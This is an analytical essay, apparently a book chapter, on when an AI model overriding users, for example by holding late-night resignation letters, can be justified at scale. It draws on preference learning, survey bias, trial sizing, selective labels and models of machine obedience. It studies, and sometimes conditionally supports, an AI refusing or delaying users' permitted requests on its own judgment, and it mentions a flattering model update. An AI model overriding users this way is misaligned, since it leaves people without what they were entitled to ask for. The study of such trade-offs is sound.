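Several recent systems for personalizing language models start from reward models, which score possible responses by how much people would like them. Developers train these models on people's choices between pairs of responses. A single reward model can't serve people who disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 51 percent of users prefer one response and 49 percent prefer another. Always giving the popular response disappoints 49 percent of users every time, while alternating between the two disappoints everyone about half the time.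 *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same problem with two users, one who wants a formal reply and one who wants a casual one. The model gives both replies nearly the same score, which satisfies neither user.

Barreto and colleagues propose a system that learns a set of shared features from many raters. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weight she gives each one, from a few of her answers. *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) use the same basic design, in which each user's score for a response is a weighted mix of scores shared by all users.

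Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With a fixed set of raters, part of the bound remains even if each of them answers infinitely many questions, because those raters may not resemble other people. With more raters, the bound falls in proportion to one over the square root of their number. For a fixed number of answers, the bound is therefore smallest when each answer comes from a different person. This result supports the pooling argument, but it assumes that the company draws its raters at random from the people it serves.

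Differences between users can even be an advantage. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studied a system that keeps learning from a fixed set of users with shared features and individual weights. He proved that its total loss from giving people the wrong response stays bounded if users' weights vary enough to reveal every underlying feature that could change which response is best. Without that variety, any learner in a broad class keeps accumulating losses, though slowly. A hundred million similar people could therefore be less informative than a smaller mixed group. The theorem also assumes a clear gap between each user's best response and the next best, so it doesn't cover close calls, such as a letter the user herself is torn about.

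Kang admits that the evidence for personalization is mixed. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a population part and a personal deviation, and penalized large deviations, a form of shrinkage. On two collections of real preferences, the personal part didn't reliably improve prediction, although the same method recovered individual differences they had planted in artificial data. Real differences may be weaker than the planted ones, or take a form the method wasn't designed to detect. An assistant that can't detect how a user differs from the average has to rely on the average, which leaves it at 69 percent in the letter example.

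### When the average itself is wrong

All these figures depend on the pooled mean being right. Suppose the system uses a mean of 1.2 when the true mean is 0.5. It will report 88 percent confidence about a new user, which exceeds the threshold, but the true figure is still 69 percent. If a right override gains 2 units of well-being and a wrong one loses 8, a company that holds the letters of 100 million such users expects to gain about 85 million units but instead loses about 109 million.

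The average squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias, the systematic part, plus its variance, the idiosyncratic part. Here the total for n users is 0.49 + 5/n, which is 0.54 for 100 users and 0.490005 for a million. After a few hundred users, bias accounts for nearly all of the error.

A user's own history gradually corrects the bias, because shrinkage gives the mean less weight as her signs accumulate. Half of the bias remains after four signs and a tenth after 36. The correction fails if the assistant also misreads her record, as it might if she writes bluntly.

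### Who answers

A bias of this kind can arise because some people give feedback and others don't. A company might ask its 500 million users whether they want late-night letters held, and get 5 million replies. Suppose exactly half of all users want this, but 1.05 percent of those who want it reply, compared with 0.95 percent of those who don't. The company will then find 52.5 percent support.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that gives the error in any such average:

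error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

N is the population size, n is the number of people whose answers the company has, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the company received it. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the answers are distributed, but it does require the recorded answers to be true.

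In the example, ρ is only 0.005, the square root is √99, or about 9.95, and σ is 0.5, so the error is about 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.04 points for a survey of 5 million people. A random sample of about 400 people, calculated as n/((N − n)ρ²), would typically have been just as accurate.

A company with 5 million users, 50,000 replies and the same correlation would also have the equivalent of about 400 random answers. Having a hundred times as many users and replies makes no difference, because the result depends on the share of users who reply, not their number. Compared with a random sample of the same size, the error grows with the square root of the population, which Meng calls the law of large populations. He warns that the more data people have, the more confident they become in wrong conclusions.

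The company also can't find ρ by studying its replies, since everyone in them replied. It would need a separate count of how many users regret their letters, which nobody has. Meng could estimate ρ for the 2016 US presidential election because officials later counted the votes. For people who said they would vote for Donald Trump, it was about −0.005, which would make the stated intentions of 2.3 million voters about as informative as 400 random answers.

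COVID-19 vaccination offered another rare chance to check, because health authorities recorded how many people had received a first dose. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of American adults with the official count:

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
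| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4 points |

In April, a week of responses to the Facebook survey gave an estimate only about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The survey's margins of error were too small to see on a graph, and the official figure fell outside them. In the Axios-Ipsos poll, the official figure fell within the margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds.

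Ipsos recruited its panel by mail from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. The Facebook survey reached only Facebook users and didn't adjust for education. People with no more than a high school education made up 21 percent of its weighted sample but 39 percent of adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Household Pulse did adjust for education and race and was still badly wrong, so adjusting for known differences is not enough. Small surveys are not automatically better. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure.

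The designers of the Facebook survey disputed the wider conclusion in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but said they had built it to detect local changes quickly, for which a constant bias does little harm. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did on March 27, when its ranking was about as bad as it ever was, and 15,000 to 20,000 people by summer. They also pointed out that ρ can rise simply because more people have been vaccinated, even if who responds doesn't change, so a value measured once may not hold later.

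Reinhart and Tibshirani also question the assumption that people answer truthfully. The Facebook survey asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one possible answer. Some unvaccinated people may have found that question easier to answer honestly. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as a possibility, but wording also matters when users are asked about an assistant. Even if every user replied, some would say they were glad the assistant had stopped them because the question made that seem the polite answer.

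*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that the same Facebook survey in India was much better for estimating weekly changes in vaccination than the vaccination rate itself. The survey received about 25,000 responses a week but overestimated the rate by a median of 39 points, which made a week's data only as accurate as a random sample of two people. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people was off by 16 points. For the change from one week to the next, the Facebook data were as accurate as a random sample of about 1,900 people. In the United States, the equivalent random sample was about 10,000 people for weekly changes and about 2,000 for the difference between men and women. However, Bradley and colleagues had found that both large American surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

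Biased feedback may therefore be good enough to show whether regret rose after an update, or whether users regret payments more often than letters. It is much less suitable for deciding whether to override, because that decision depends on whether the actual rate of regret reaches a threshold, such as 80 percent. If the feedback overstates regret by 17 points, a true rate of 68 percent will appear to be 85 percent, which is above the threshold.

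Unlike a survey, an assistant can record what every user does. For the requests themselves, the sample is the whole population (n = N), so Meng's identity gives an error of zero. But the company needs to know whether users were glad of an override afterwards, and it learns this only from those who mention it. Users who leave in anger supply no further data.

### What pooled choices leave out

A company could get feedback from every user and still go wrong when combining it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute this problem to hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data used to train a preference model. They imagine an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help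 low-income students pay for college. If the data doesn't identify who gave which answer, the model learns to mention the grants less. Most students then have a little less to read, but a few may miss out on college as a result.

Suppose an AI overrides users by holding letters they ask it to send late at night, and this makes 80 percent of users better off by 1 and the other 20 percent worse off by 10. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the override does harm as a policy for everyone. But if users choose between having letters held and having them sent, 80 percent choose to have them held, and a reward model trained on those choices will score the override higher. This would happen even if the minority lost 1,000 each, because a choice records which option someone prefers but not by how much. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, the override is justified only if the probability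 that it suits the user is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. The pooled choices show that it suits 80 percent of users, but they don't contain the stakes needed to see that 80 percent is too low.

The standard method for learning preferences from many people's choices gives each option a single score and adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict how often people choose one option over another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare every pair equally often, the scores rank options by the average share of comparisons they win, as a voting rule called the Borda count does.

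The Borda count is a majority vote when there are two options, but with three it can go against the majority. Suppose raters compare sending a letter, holding it until morning and showing a long warning. Sixty percent like sending best, then holding, then the warning. The other 40 percent like holding best, then the warning, then sending. Sending wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the other options. Holding wins 40 percent against sending but all of its comparisons with the warning, averaging 70 percent, so the model ranks it first. If the company had left out the warning, sending would have come first. An override can therefore look popular because of a third option that nobody liked best. The 60 percent could also change the outcome by pretending to like holding least, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport in this way.

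The standard method ranks options by their average benefit in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They don't claim that strong preferences should always get full weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

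Later work measures the size of this problem and looks for ways around it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people choose somewhat randomly, but more consistently when more is at stake. It shows that, in an idealized case, the standard method weights each user according to how variable her choices are, so someone who cares so much that she always chooses the same way has almost no influence. In the letter example, about 58 percent of choices favor the override under the paper's model, and the minority's large losses barely affect that figure.

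Their remedy is to train the model to predict which option the majority chooses in each pair, instead of how often people choose it. This gives the right ranking when users' differences from the average are symmetric, so that large losses are as common as equally large gains. In tests on simulated people modeled on real ones, it cut disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. But holding letters does not meet the symmetry condition, because most users gain a little and a few lose a lot. The majority therefore still chooses the override, and the remedy makes the same mistake as the standard method.

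Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that even with infinitely many users, if each makes a single comparison, every method can fall far short of the best achievable average benefit on some population. When people choose a perfect option over a worthless one 99.3 percent of the time, the best policy can be about 2.5 times as good for the average user as the one a method finds. This is a worst case, and the gap may be much smaller in ordinary populations. Gölz and colleagues also find that Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, has the best possible guarantee, while the standard method can do far worse. The difficulty would disappear if one user compared the same options many times, because the consistency of her choices would reveal how much she cared, which is information about the individual that a single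 comparison does not provide.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible benefits for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting people's answers. They tested the method on raters' comparisons of chatbot responses. Half of the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and half which was more harmless, and the researchers removed the labels that distinguished the two. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89 percent of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the two were mixed, which showed that the method had detected the missing label.

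The researchers then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the mixed data ranked the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of these prompts. Another version of their method, which estimates a range of scores for each answer, did so for 32 percent when it ranked answers by their average score. When it ranked them by the bottom 1 percent of their range, the figure fell to 13 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions was only about two points below the standard model's. Estimating the range therefore helped only when the model used it cautiously, by ranking answers on the low end.

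An assistant could use the same approach before overriding a user. If the estimated range for holding a letter included large losses for some users, the assistant could ask this user which group she belonged to. But the method still relies on users' choices, so with only two options to compare, it can't distinguish a minority that loses 10 from one that loses 2.

Someone must also decide whose benefit the estimate should serve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of such training, leaves open whether the goal should be the average benefit, the benefit to a subgroup, the benefit to each person or a compromise that is robust across people. In the letter example, under a single policy that maximizes the average benefit, the assistant sends everyone's letters. Under a personalized policy, it holds them for the 80 percent and sends them for the 20 percent,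 if it can tell which group each user is in.

Numerical ratings would supply some of the information that choices leave out. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to direct measurements of benefit recovers the average benefit, even with hidden context. A company could ask people to rate how much a held letter had harmed them, as well as asking whether they minded. It would then need to determine whether a 10 from one user meant the same as a 10 from another.

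## How much testing a policy for millions of users needs

A company with more users should test an override on more people first, but the best test size grows only with the square root of the number of users. If a company grows from 1 million users to 100 million, the best test becomes about ten times larger, while the share of users in it falls by about 90%. But a test of any size can give the wrong answer if it measures the wrong outcome, and once an override applies to everyone, the company can't see what would have happened without it.

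### Trying a policy on some users first

Suppose a company doesn't know whether users are better off if its assistant holds late-night resignation letters until morning. To find out, it holds the letters of n randomly chosen users, sends the letters of another n immediately, and asks both groups a week later how things turned out. Then it applies the better option to everyone else. A test that is too small may lead the company to choose the worse option for nearly all its users, while one that is too large gives too many people the worse option, because half of the participants always get it.

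Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, proved that for large populations the best trial size grows in proportion to the square root of the population. Each extra participant adds about the same expected harm, because she may get the worse treatment, but the benefit of adding her shrinks as the trial grows. With n people in each group, the trial is likely to pick the wrong treatment only when the difference between the two is small, roughly proportional to 1/√n. The chance of a mistake and the harm it does to each later patient both fall at that rate, so the expected harm per later patient is proportional to 1/n. The total expected harm has the form an + bN/n, where N is the population and a and b are constants, and it is lowest when n = √(bN/a).

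One of the paper's examples is a vaccine for Navajo children. About 108,000 children would be born over 20 years, and the best trial would vaccinate 3,162 of them and give 1,585 a placebo, about 4 percent of the children in all.

Feit and Berman (2019), in *Test & Roll*, derived an exact formula for marketing tests of two options that look equally promising beforehand. The best number of people in each arm of the test is

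n = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²] − ¾(s/σ)².

Here s is the standard deviation of outcomes among people who get the same option, and σ is the prior spread, meaning how far the company expects an option's true average to lie from its best guess. If users rate their outcomes on a 100-point scale, s might be 20 and σ might be 2, so s/σ is 10. For a million users, n is then √(25,000,000 + 5,625) − 75, or about 4,900.

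| Users | People in each arm | Share of users tested | Chance of choosing the worse option | Share of possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 25% | 43% |
| 1 million | 4,900 | 1% | 4.5% | 2% |
| 100 million | 49,900 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The possible gain is how much better the company would do than by choosing at random if it already knew the better option. The chance of choosing the worse option is (1/π) × arctan(s/(σ√n)). This is twice the figure from Feit and Berman's formula, which covers only the case where the company picks the first option although the second is better, because the opposite mistake is equally likely.

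After the test, the company should choose the option with the higher average, however small its lead. Many companies wait for a statistically significant difference, which requires much larger tests. In Feit and Berman's example of a website with 100,000 visitors, the best test has 2,284 people in each arm and picks the worse page 10 percent of the time. A conventional test with 18,468 people in each arm would be wrong only 3.6 percent of the time, but the site would get 476 fewer clicks. Most of the mistakes the larger test avoids involve pages that do almost equally well. Stallard and colleagues found the same pattern in a drug trial with about 100 patients. If a drug only just broke even, their rule would recommend it 39 percent of the time, but the rule would almost never miss a drug that raised the success rate from 20 to 35 percent.

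So having more users is a reason to learn more before choosing, but not to choose by a stricter rule. However many users there are, the company still picks the option with the better expected result, just as the number of users canceled out of the threshold formula. If a wrong override does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the company should count that difference in the outcome it measures rather than make the rule stricter.

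### Choosing a test size without a good prior

The formula requires an estimate of σ, which a company may not have for a new kind of override. *How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) analyzes the same two-stage problem without that estimate. It shows that testing more than a third of the population is always worse than testing a third, but that no smaller size can be ruled out. Even a rough estimate of the effect size narrows the range a lot. If the difference between the options is a tenth of the combined standard deviation of outcomes, the best test includes 28 percent of a population of 500 but 5.6 percent of a population of 20,000.

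They also ran simulations based on a real job-training experiment, where earnings varied so much that testing about a third of 20,000 people was close to the best choice. Testing half of them lowered the chance of choosing the worse option from 18.7 to 14.5 percent, but increased the total loss because more people got the worse option during the test. The one-third limit applies only when there are two options. With three or more, such as warning, holding and refusing, comparing losses no longer rules out any test size if outcomes vary even slightly more under one option than another.

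A company usually has many policies to test. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) considers a company that divides 250 million test places equally among its ideas, and finds that if tests cost nothing to run, the company should run several orders of magnitude more of them than is usual today, each with fewer people. This is good advice for finding improvements, but less good for ruling out harm. Suppose holding a letter does severe damage to one user in 10,000. A test with 4,900 people in the arm where letters are held has only a 39 percent chance of including at least one such user, while a test with 49,900 has a 99 percent chance. A company with 100 million users can therefore find rare harms that a smaller company would miss, but it will also do that damage to 10,000 people if it adopts the policy for everyone without checking for such harm.

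N counts only the people the decision will affect, so an assistant with 100 million users may have an N of 1 million for resignation letters. Stallard and colleagues also analyze the case where a better treatment may replace the current one at any time. The best trial size then grows with the square root of the number of patients expected before the replacement. If a million people a year ask for resignation letters and the company replaces its model every three months, N is 250,000, and the best test has about 2,400 people in each arm instead of 4,900.

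### When a larger test makes things worse

These formulas assume that the company measures the outcome it cares about. Feit and Berman had to use clicks in place of profit in their website example. For an override, the company would probably use what people say a week later. Suppose holding letters really lowers people's ratings by 1 point on average, but those whose letters were held add 2 points out of politeness. Holding then appears better by 1 point. Because the measure is biased, a larger test makes the company more likely to choose holding by mistake. It would do so 64 percent of the time with 100 people in each arm, and 99 percent of the time with 4,900.

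The formulas also assume that users don't affect each other, so a small test can miss harm that grows as more users are affected. In the earlier example of blocked payments, each wrongly blocked user added a ten-millionth of a unit to every other user's loss. In a test with 49,900 people, this effect adds at most 0.005 units to a loss of 8. If the assistant is then wrong for all 100 million users, the effect adds 10 units. At 85 percent confidence, the override would appear to gain 0.5 units per user in the test, but the full release would have an expected loss of 1 unit per user. The company could test the override on whole towns or workplaces instead of scattered individuals, though it would then have far fewer independent groups to compare.

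Finally, the formulas treat the choice as permanent. A company could instead keep shifting users toward whichever option is doing better so far. In the website example, this adds only 136 clicks to the roughly 69,500 that a single well-sized test produces. The larger problem is that users and models change after the test ends, so the company needs a way to check whether its choice is still right.

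### What a company stops seeing

The assistant's own records are a poor check on its policy for overriding users. If it refuses to send a letter, nobody finds out whether the user would have regretted sending it, whereas she may say so if the letter is sent and she regrets it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where we never learn whether a defendant kept in jail before trial would have come to court. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where agencies learn about some outcomes, such as foster placement, only in cases they chose to investigate.

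When many judges decide cases, researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes. One judge might detain a defendant whom another would release, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to learn more accurate predictions. This method doesn't work for copies of an assistant that follow a single override policy, because they all block the same letters.

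A company can log everything its model read, which gives an assistant one advantage over judges, who may notice things in court that nobody writes down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decisions depend on unrecorded information, the data may establish only a range for how well an algorithm would do. To get a single figure, the company also needs every kind of case to have some chance of either decision. A fixed rule that always blocks angry letters written after midnight fails this condition, because those letters are never allowed through.

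Retraining on the surviving records can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an extreme example that also applies to letters. Suppose no user would regret sending their letter, but the assistant blocks the 90 percent who write bluntly and sends letters only for the polite 10 percent. The company then sees outcomes only for polite users, all of them content. If it retrains the model on that data, the model will give tone as much weight as its settings allow. If the company could retrain on everyone's outcomes, the model would give tone no weight.

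Their remedy is to set limits on how likely each unseen outcome could be and train the model for the worst case within those limits. In simulated lending, this did almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. But narrowing the limits requires outside knowledge, and without any they run from 0 to 100 percent.

Users also adapt. After the assistant blocks an angry letter, the user may learn to sound calm, ask for the letter in two halves, or stop asking. The company then sees fewer angry letters and may conclude that the policy is working.

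A model can also underestimate a risk because earlier warnings helped prevent harm. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes medical risk scores that become "victims of their own success". When a score shows that patients with high blood pressure are in danger, doctors treat them and fewer fall ill. A new score based on those patients then underestimates the danger of high blood pressure. Similarly, if an assistant's warnings prevent most regrettable letters, an updated model may rate late-night letters as safe and stop giving warnings.

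Repeated updating doesn't necessarily fix this, even if the predictions settle down. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent risk without treatment and a 10 percent risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk. The prediction could settle at 30 percent, leading to partial treatment that leaves the risk at 30 percent. The prediction would be accurate, but the patient would get too little treatment.

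### Holdout groups and staged rollout

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a holdout group, a random set of people for whom nobody uses the score. Their outcomes show what happens without it, so a new model can learn from them. Patients who got a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because their doctors had reasons not to treat them. Similarly, the outcomes of users whose letters the assistant chose to send can't show what would have happened to the users it refused if it had sent their letters too.

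Assuming that the true risks drift over time, they prove that the total loss from errors grows at least in proportion to the number of users, unless the company has a holdout group (users deliberately left out of the policy) or something else that tracks the risks almost perfectly. With a holdout group, the loss can grow as slowly as N to the power of 2/3, where N is the number of users, as long as the company also updates the model more often as it grows. A thousand times as many users would then mean about a hundred times the loss, so the loss per user falls with scale, as it does under the square-root rule.

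Leaving people out raises an ethical problem in medicine. Their main example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Women in the holdout group would be at greater risk. They argue that a holdout group limits the harm to a few people, whereas an outdated score harms everyone. They accept that the argument fails if it is intolerable for even one person to go without the score. For overrides, a holdout group is usually easier to defend, since the people in it get what they asked for. It is harder to defend when the assistant blocks payments to obvious fraudsters.

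If a company with 100 million users holds out 0.1 percent of them from an override, it has 100,000 people for comparison. That is enough to estimate their average rating to within about 0.12 points if they all reply. If only some reply, the comparison is fair only if the override doesn't change who replies, and people angry about a refusal may well reply at a different rate. Kallus proved that even a perfect comparison of averages can't generally show how many individuals the override harmed.

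Companies usually release a change in stages as well. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system developed at Uber. In the paper's sample schedule, a feature goes to 1 percent of users on the first day, then 5, 20, 50 and finally 100 percent on the fifth day. Until the last day, an equally large control group keeps the old version. The system continuously compares the two groups and alerts the developers if the new version does worse, so that either they or the system can withdraw it.

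Checking so often risks false alarms, because one of many comparisons is likely to look bad by chance. Zhao and colleagues use a statistical test designed for repeated checks. They also account for the dependence between sessions by the same person, because ignoring it made false alarms more common.

Early stages mainly limit the damage from a bad release. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) distinguishes them from the 50 percent stage, which gives the most precise estimate of a feature's effect. It also says that if developers change a feature, it should go through the whole process again. Otherwise, users in the later stages are testing something different from what earlier users tried.

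This system suits problems that appear quickly, such as crashes or failed logins. A user who loses a job offer because the assistant held her letter may not find out for a month, and by then a five-day rollout would have reached everyone. The last stage also removes the control group. A company releasing an override should therefore wait longer between stages and keep a holdout group after the last one. It also has to compare the right outcomes. OpenAI ran A/B tests, which compare two versions on random groups of users, and still released the flattering ChatGPT update.

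### Policies that cannot be undone

Rollback, which returns everyone to the earlier version, limits the damage from a bad policy only if the policy's effects stop when the policy does. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied decisions that can't be undone, such as developing wild land. If we preserve the land today, we can still develop it later, but we can't undo the development. When we expect to learn more, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

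Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives this option value as

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E means the expected value and the benefits are those of the later period. The first term is what we can expect if we learn the facts before choosing, and the second is what we can expect if we choose now. The difference is never negative, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

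Take the earlier override with an 85 percent chance of gaining 2 units for each of 100 million users and a 15 percent chance of costing each of them 8. Suppose these effects occur in each of two periods, and that using the override in the first period, even on a few people, shows which case is true. If the override is irreversible, anyone who had it in the first period also bears its effects in the second. The expected totals, in millions of units, are:

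| Choice in the first period | Override can be undone | Override cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 220 | 100 |
| Test on 1% of users | 170.5 | 169.3 |
| Wait without learning anything, then release | 50 | 50 |

If the company can undo the override, it should release it immediately but keep a small holdout group, because it can withdraw the override after one period if the comparison shows it was wrong. If the company can't undo the override, it should test first, because releasing immediately brings an expected 50 million units in the first period but gives up an option worth 170 − 50 = 120 million in the second.

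The company's 85 percent confidence is above the 80 percent threshold, but it isn't enough for an irreversible release. With these numbers, the company should release immediately only if its confidence is above about 89 percent, and the test isn't worth running if its confidence is below about 7 percent. These two cutoffs resemble Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for doctors.

The 89 percent figure is the same for any number of users, but only a company with many users can first test an irreversible override on 1 percent of them. Scale is therefore a reason to require more confidence before an immediate, irreversible release, because a large company could easily run a small test first. This reason no longer applies once the company has run the test.

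Testing also has option value only for errors shared across users. If the company already knew that the override was right for 85 percent of users and wrong for 15 percent, but had no way to tell them apart, it would learn nothing from a test. The option value would be zero, and the company should release the override at once or not at all, depending on whether 85 percent meets the threshold.

Economists disagree about how far the argument for caution extends. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that grow in proportion to the investment. Several later papers argued that it often fails when the size of the investment can vary and benefits are not proportional to it, as in most staged rollouts. Narain and colleagues reply that the exceptions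 are unusual and probably don't matter much in practice.

The size of the option value also varies. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than basic questions about the forests' worth. But in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more for a year was worth over 75 percent of what people would pay for the cleanup. For overrides, a bad estimate of the gains and losses could easily matter more than the option value.

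Delay can also hurt users. If the override in the table is right, testing it on 1 percent of users for one period denies the other 99 million a benefit of 2 units each. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner, especially if society can reverse the adoption. In the table, waiting without learning anything is the worst choice in both columns. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case for a company adopting AI, which can learn from a limited pilot and still choose to stop.

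Complying can be irreversible too. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where money spent on prevention may be impossible to recover, but the damage from waiting may also be impossible to undo. If an assistant lets a user pay a fraudster, her money is usually gone for good. It also can't take back a resignation letter after her manager has read it, but if it holds the letter until morning, she can still send it. Option value therefore favors a short delay, though it also favors testing that delay on a small group before applying it to everyone. It gives much less support to refusing to send the letter, and none to holding it past a deadline.

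## Mathematical models of a machine that may disobey

A machine that uses a person's orders to infer what she wants can serve her better than one that always obeys, because people sometimes order the wrong thing. This depends on a correct model of her. If the model leaves out something she values, the machine disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. More orders make a correct model more useful, but they don't add a missing value to a faulty one.

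### A person who sometimes gives the wrong order

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who knows what she wants and a machine that doesn't. In each round she orders one of several actions. The machine sees the order and then takes whichever action it estimates is best for her, which may be a different one. Every action has features, such as how soon a letter goes out and how polite it is. The value of action a to her is

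R(a) = θ · φ(a),

where φ(a) lists the action's features and θ lists the weight she gives each one. The machine can see the features but has to infer the weights from her orders.

The user usually orders the best action, and she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The probability that she orders action a is proportional to exp(R(a)/β), where R(a) is how well off the action leaves her and β is how noisy her choices are. When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and as β grows, her orders become random. Suppose β is 2 and she can have the assistant send her resignation letter now or hold it until morning. If holding it would leave her better off by 2 units, she still orders the assistant to send it 27 percent of the time. If holding it would leave her worse off by 8, she orders it sent 98 percent of the time.

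Milli and colleagues define the machine's obedience, Oₙ, as the probability that it follows her nth order. Its autonomy advantage, Δₙ, is the expected extra reward over following that order:

Δₙ = E[R(machine's action) − R(her order)].

A machine that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of zero, so a machine can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

### When the model is right

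The best machine updates its beliefs about her weights after each order and takes the action that is best for its average estimate of those weights. Milli and colleagues prove that if its model and starting beliefs are correct, Δₙ is at least zero in every round. The machine can always obey, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to do better.

Her order to send the letter is evidence that waiting would hurt her. Suppose that before the order, the assistant is 85 percent confident that she would be better off if it held the letter. A user who would lose 8 by waiting is 3.7 times as likely to give the order as one who would gain 2. The order therefore lowers the assistant's confidence to 61 percent, which is below the threshold of 80 percent, so it should send the letter. It should override her only if its confidence before the order was above about 94 percent.

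The best machine follows every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Each order from such a person rules out all the weights that would have made another action better, so the machine never has a reason to choose differently. With anyone else, it obeys less as it learns. If its estimate of her weights converges on the truth, then

Δₙ − Δ̄ₙ → 0 and Oₙ − Qₙ → 0,

where Δ̄ₙ is the advantage of always taking the best action and Qₙ is the probability that her order was the best one. Eventually the machine follows only the orders that are right.

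Milli and colleagues simulated this with 10 actions, 10 features and β set to 2, drawing the weights and features at random. As the machine became less obedient, its advantage rose to the maximum. When the person's orders were noisier, the machine could gain more in the long run but learned more slowly, because each order revealed less.

The simulated machine used a simpler method than the best one. It had no starting beliefs and picked the weights that made her orders most probable. Such a machine follows her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best. The best machine may disobey even that order, because its starting beliefs can outweigh it. An assistant that has learned from many other users has strong starting beliefs about each new one. It should use those beliefs if they are right, but a systematic error in them does the most damage to new users, who have given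 the fewest orders to correct it.

The simpler machine also behaves the same way even with the wrong value of β, because the error rescales all the weights equally. The best machine doesn't have this protection. If the assistant in the letter example wrongly took β to be 20, it would remain 82 percent confident after her order and hold the letter. A company that overestimates how careless its users are will therefore override too many of them.

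Neither result helps if people's errors aren't random. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared several kinds of irrational behavior and found that wrongly assuming people are rational apart from random mistakes impaired inference much more than the irrationality itself did. A short-sighted person, for example, may choose one path because she can't see where the other one leads. If millions of users are short-sighted at one in the morning, their mistakes are all biased in the same direction.

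### When the model lacks a feature

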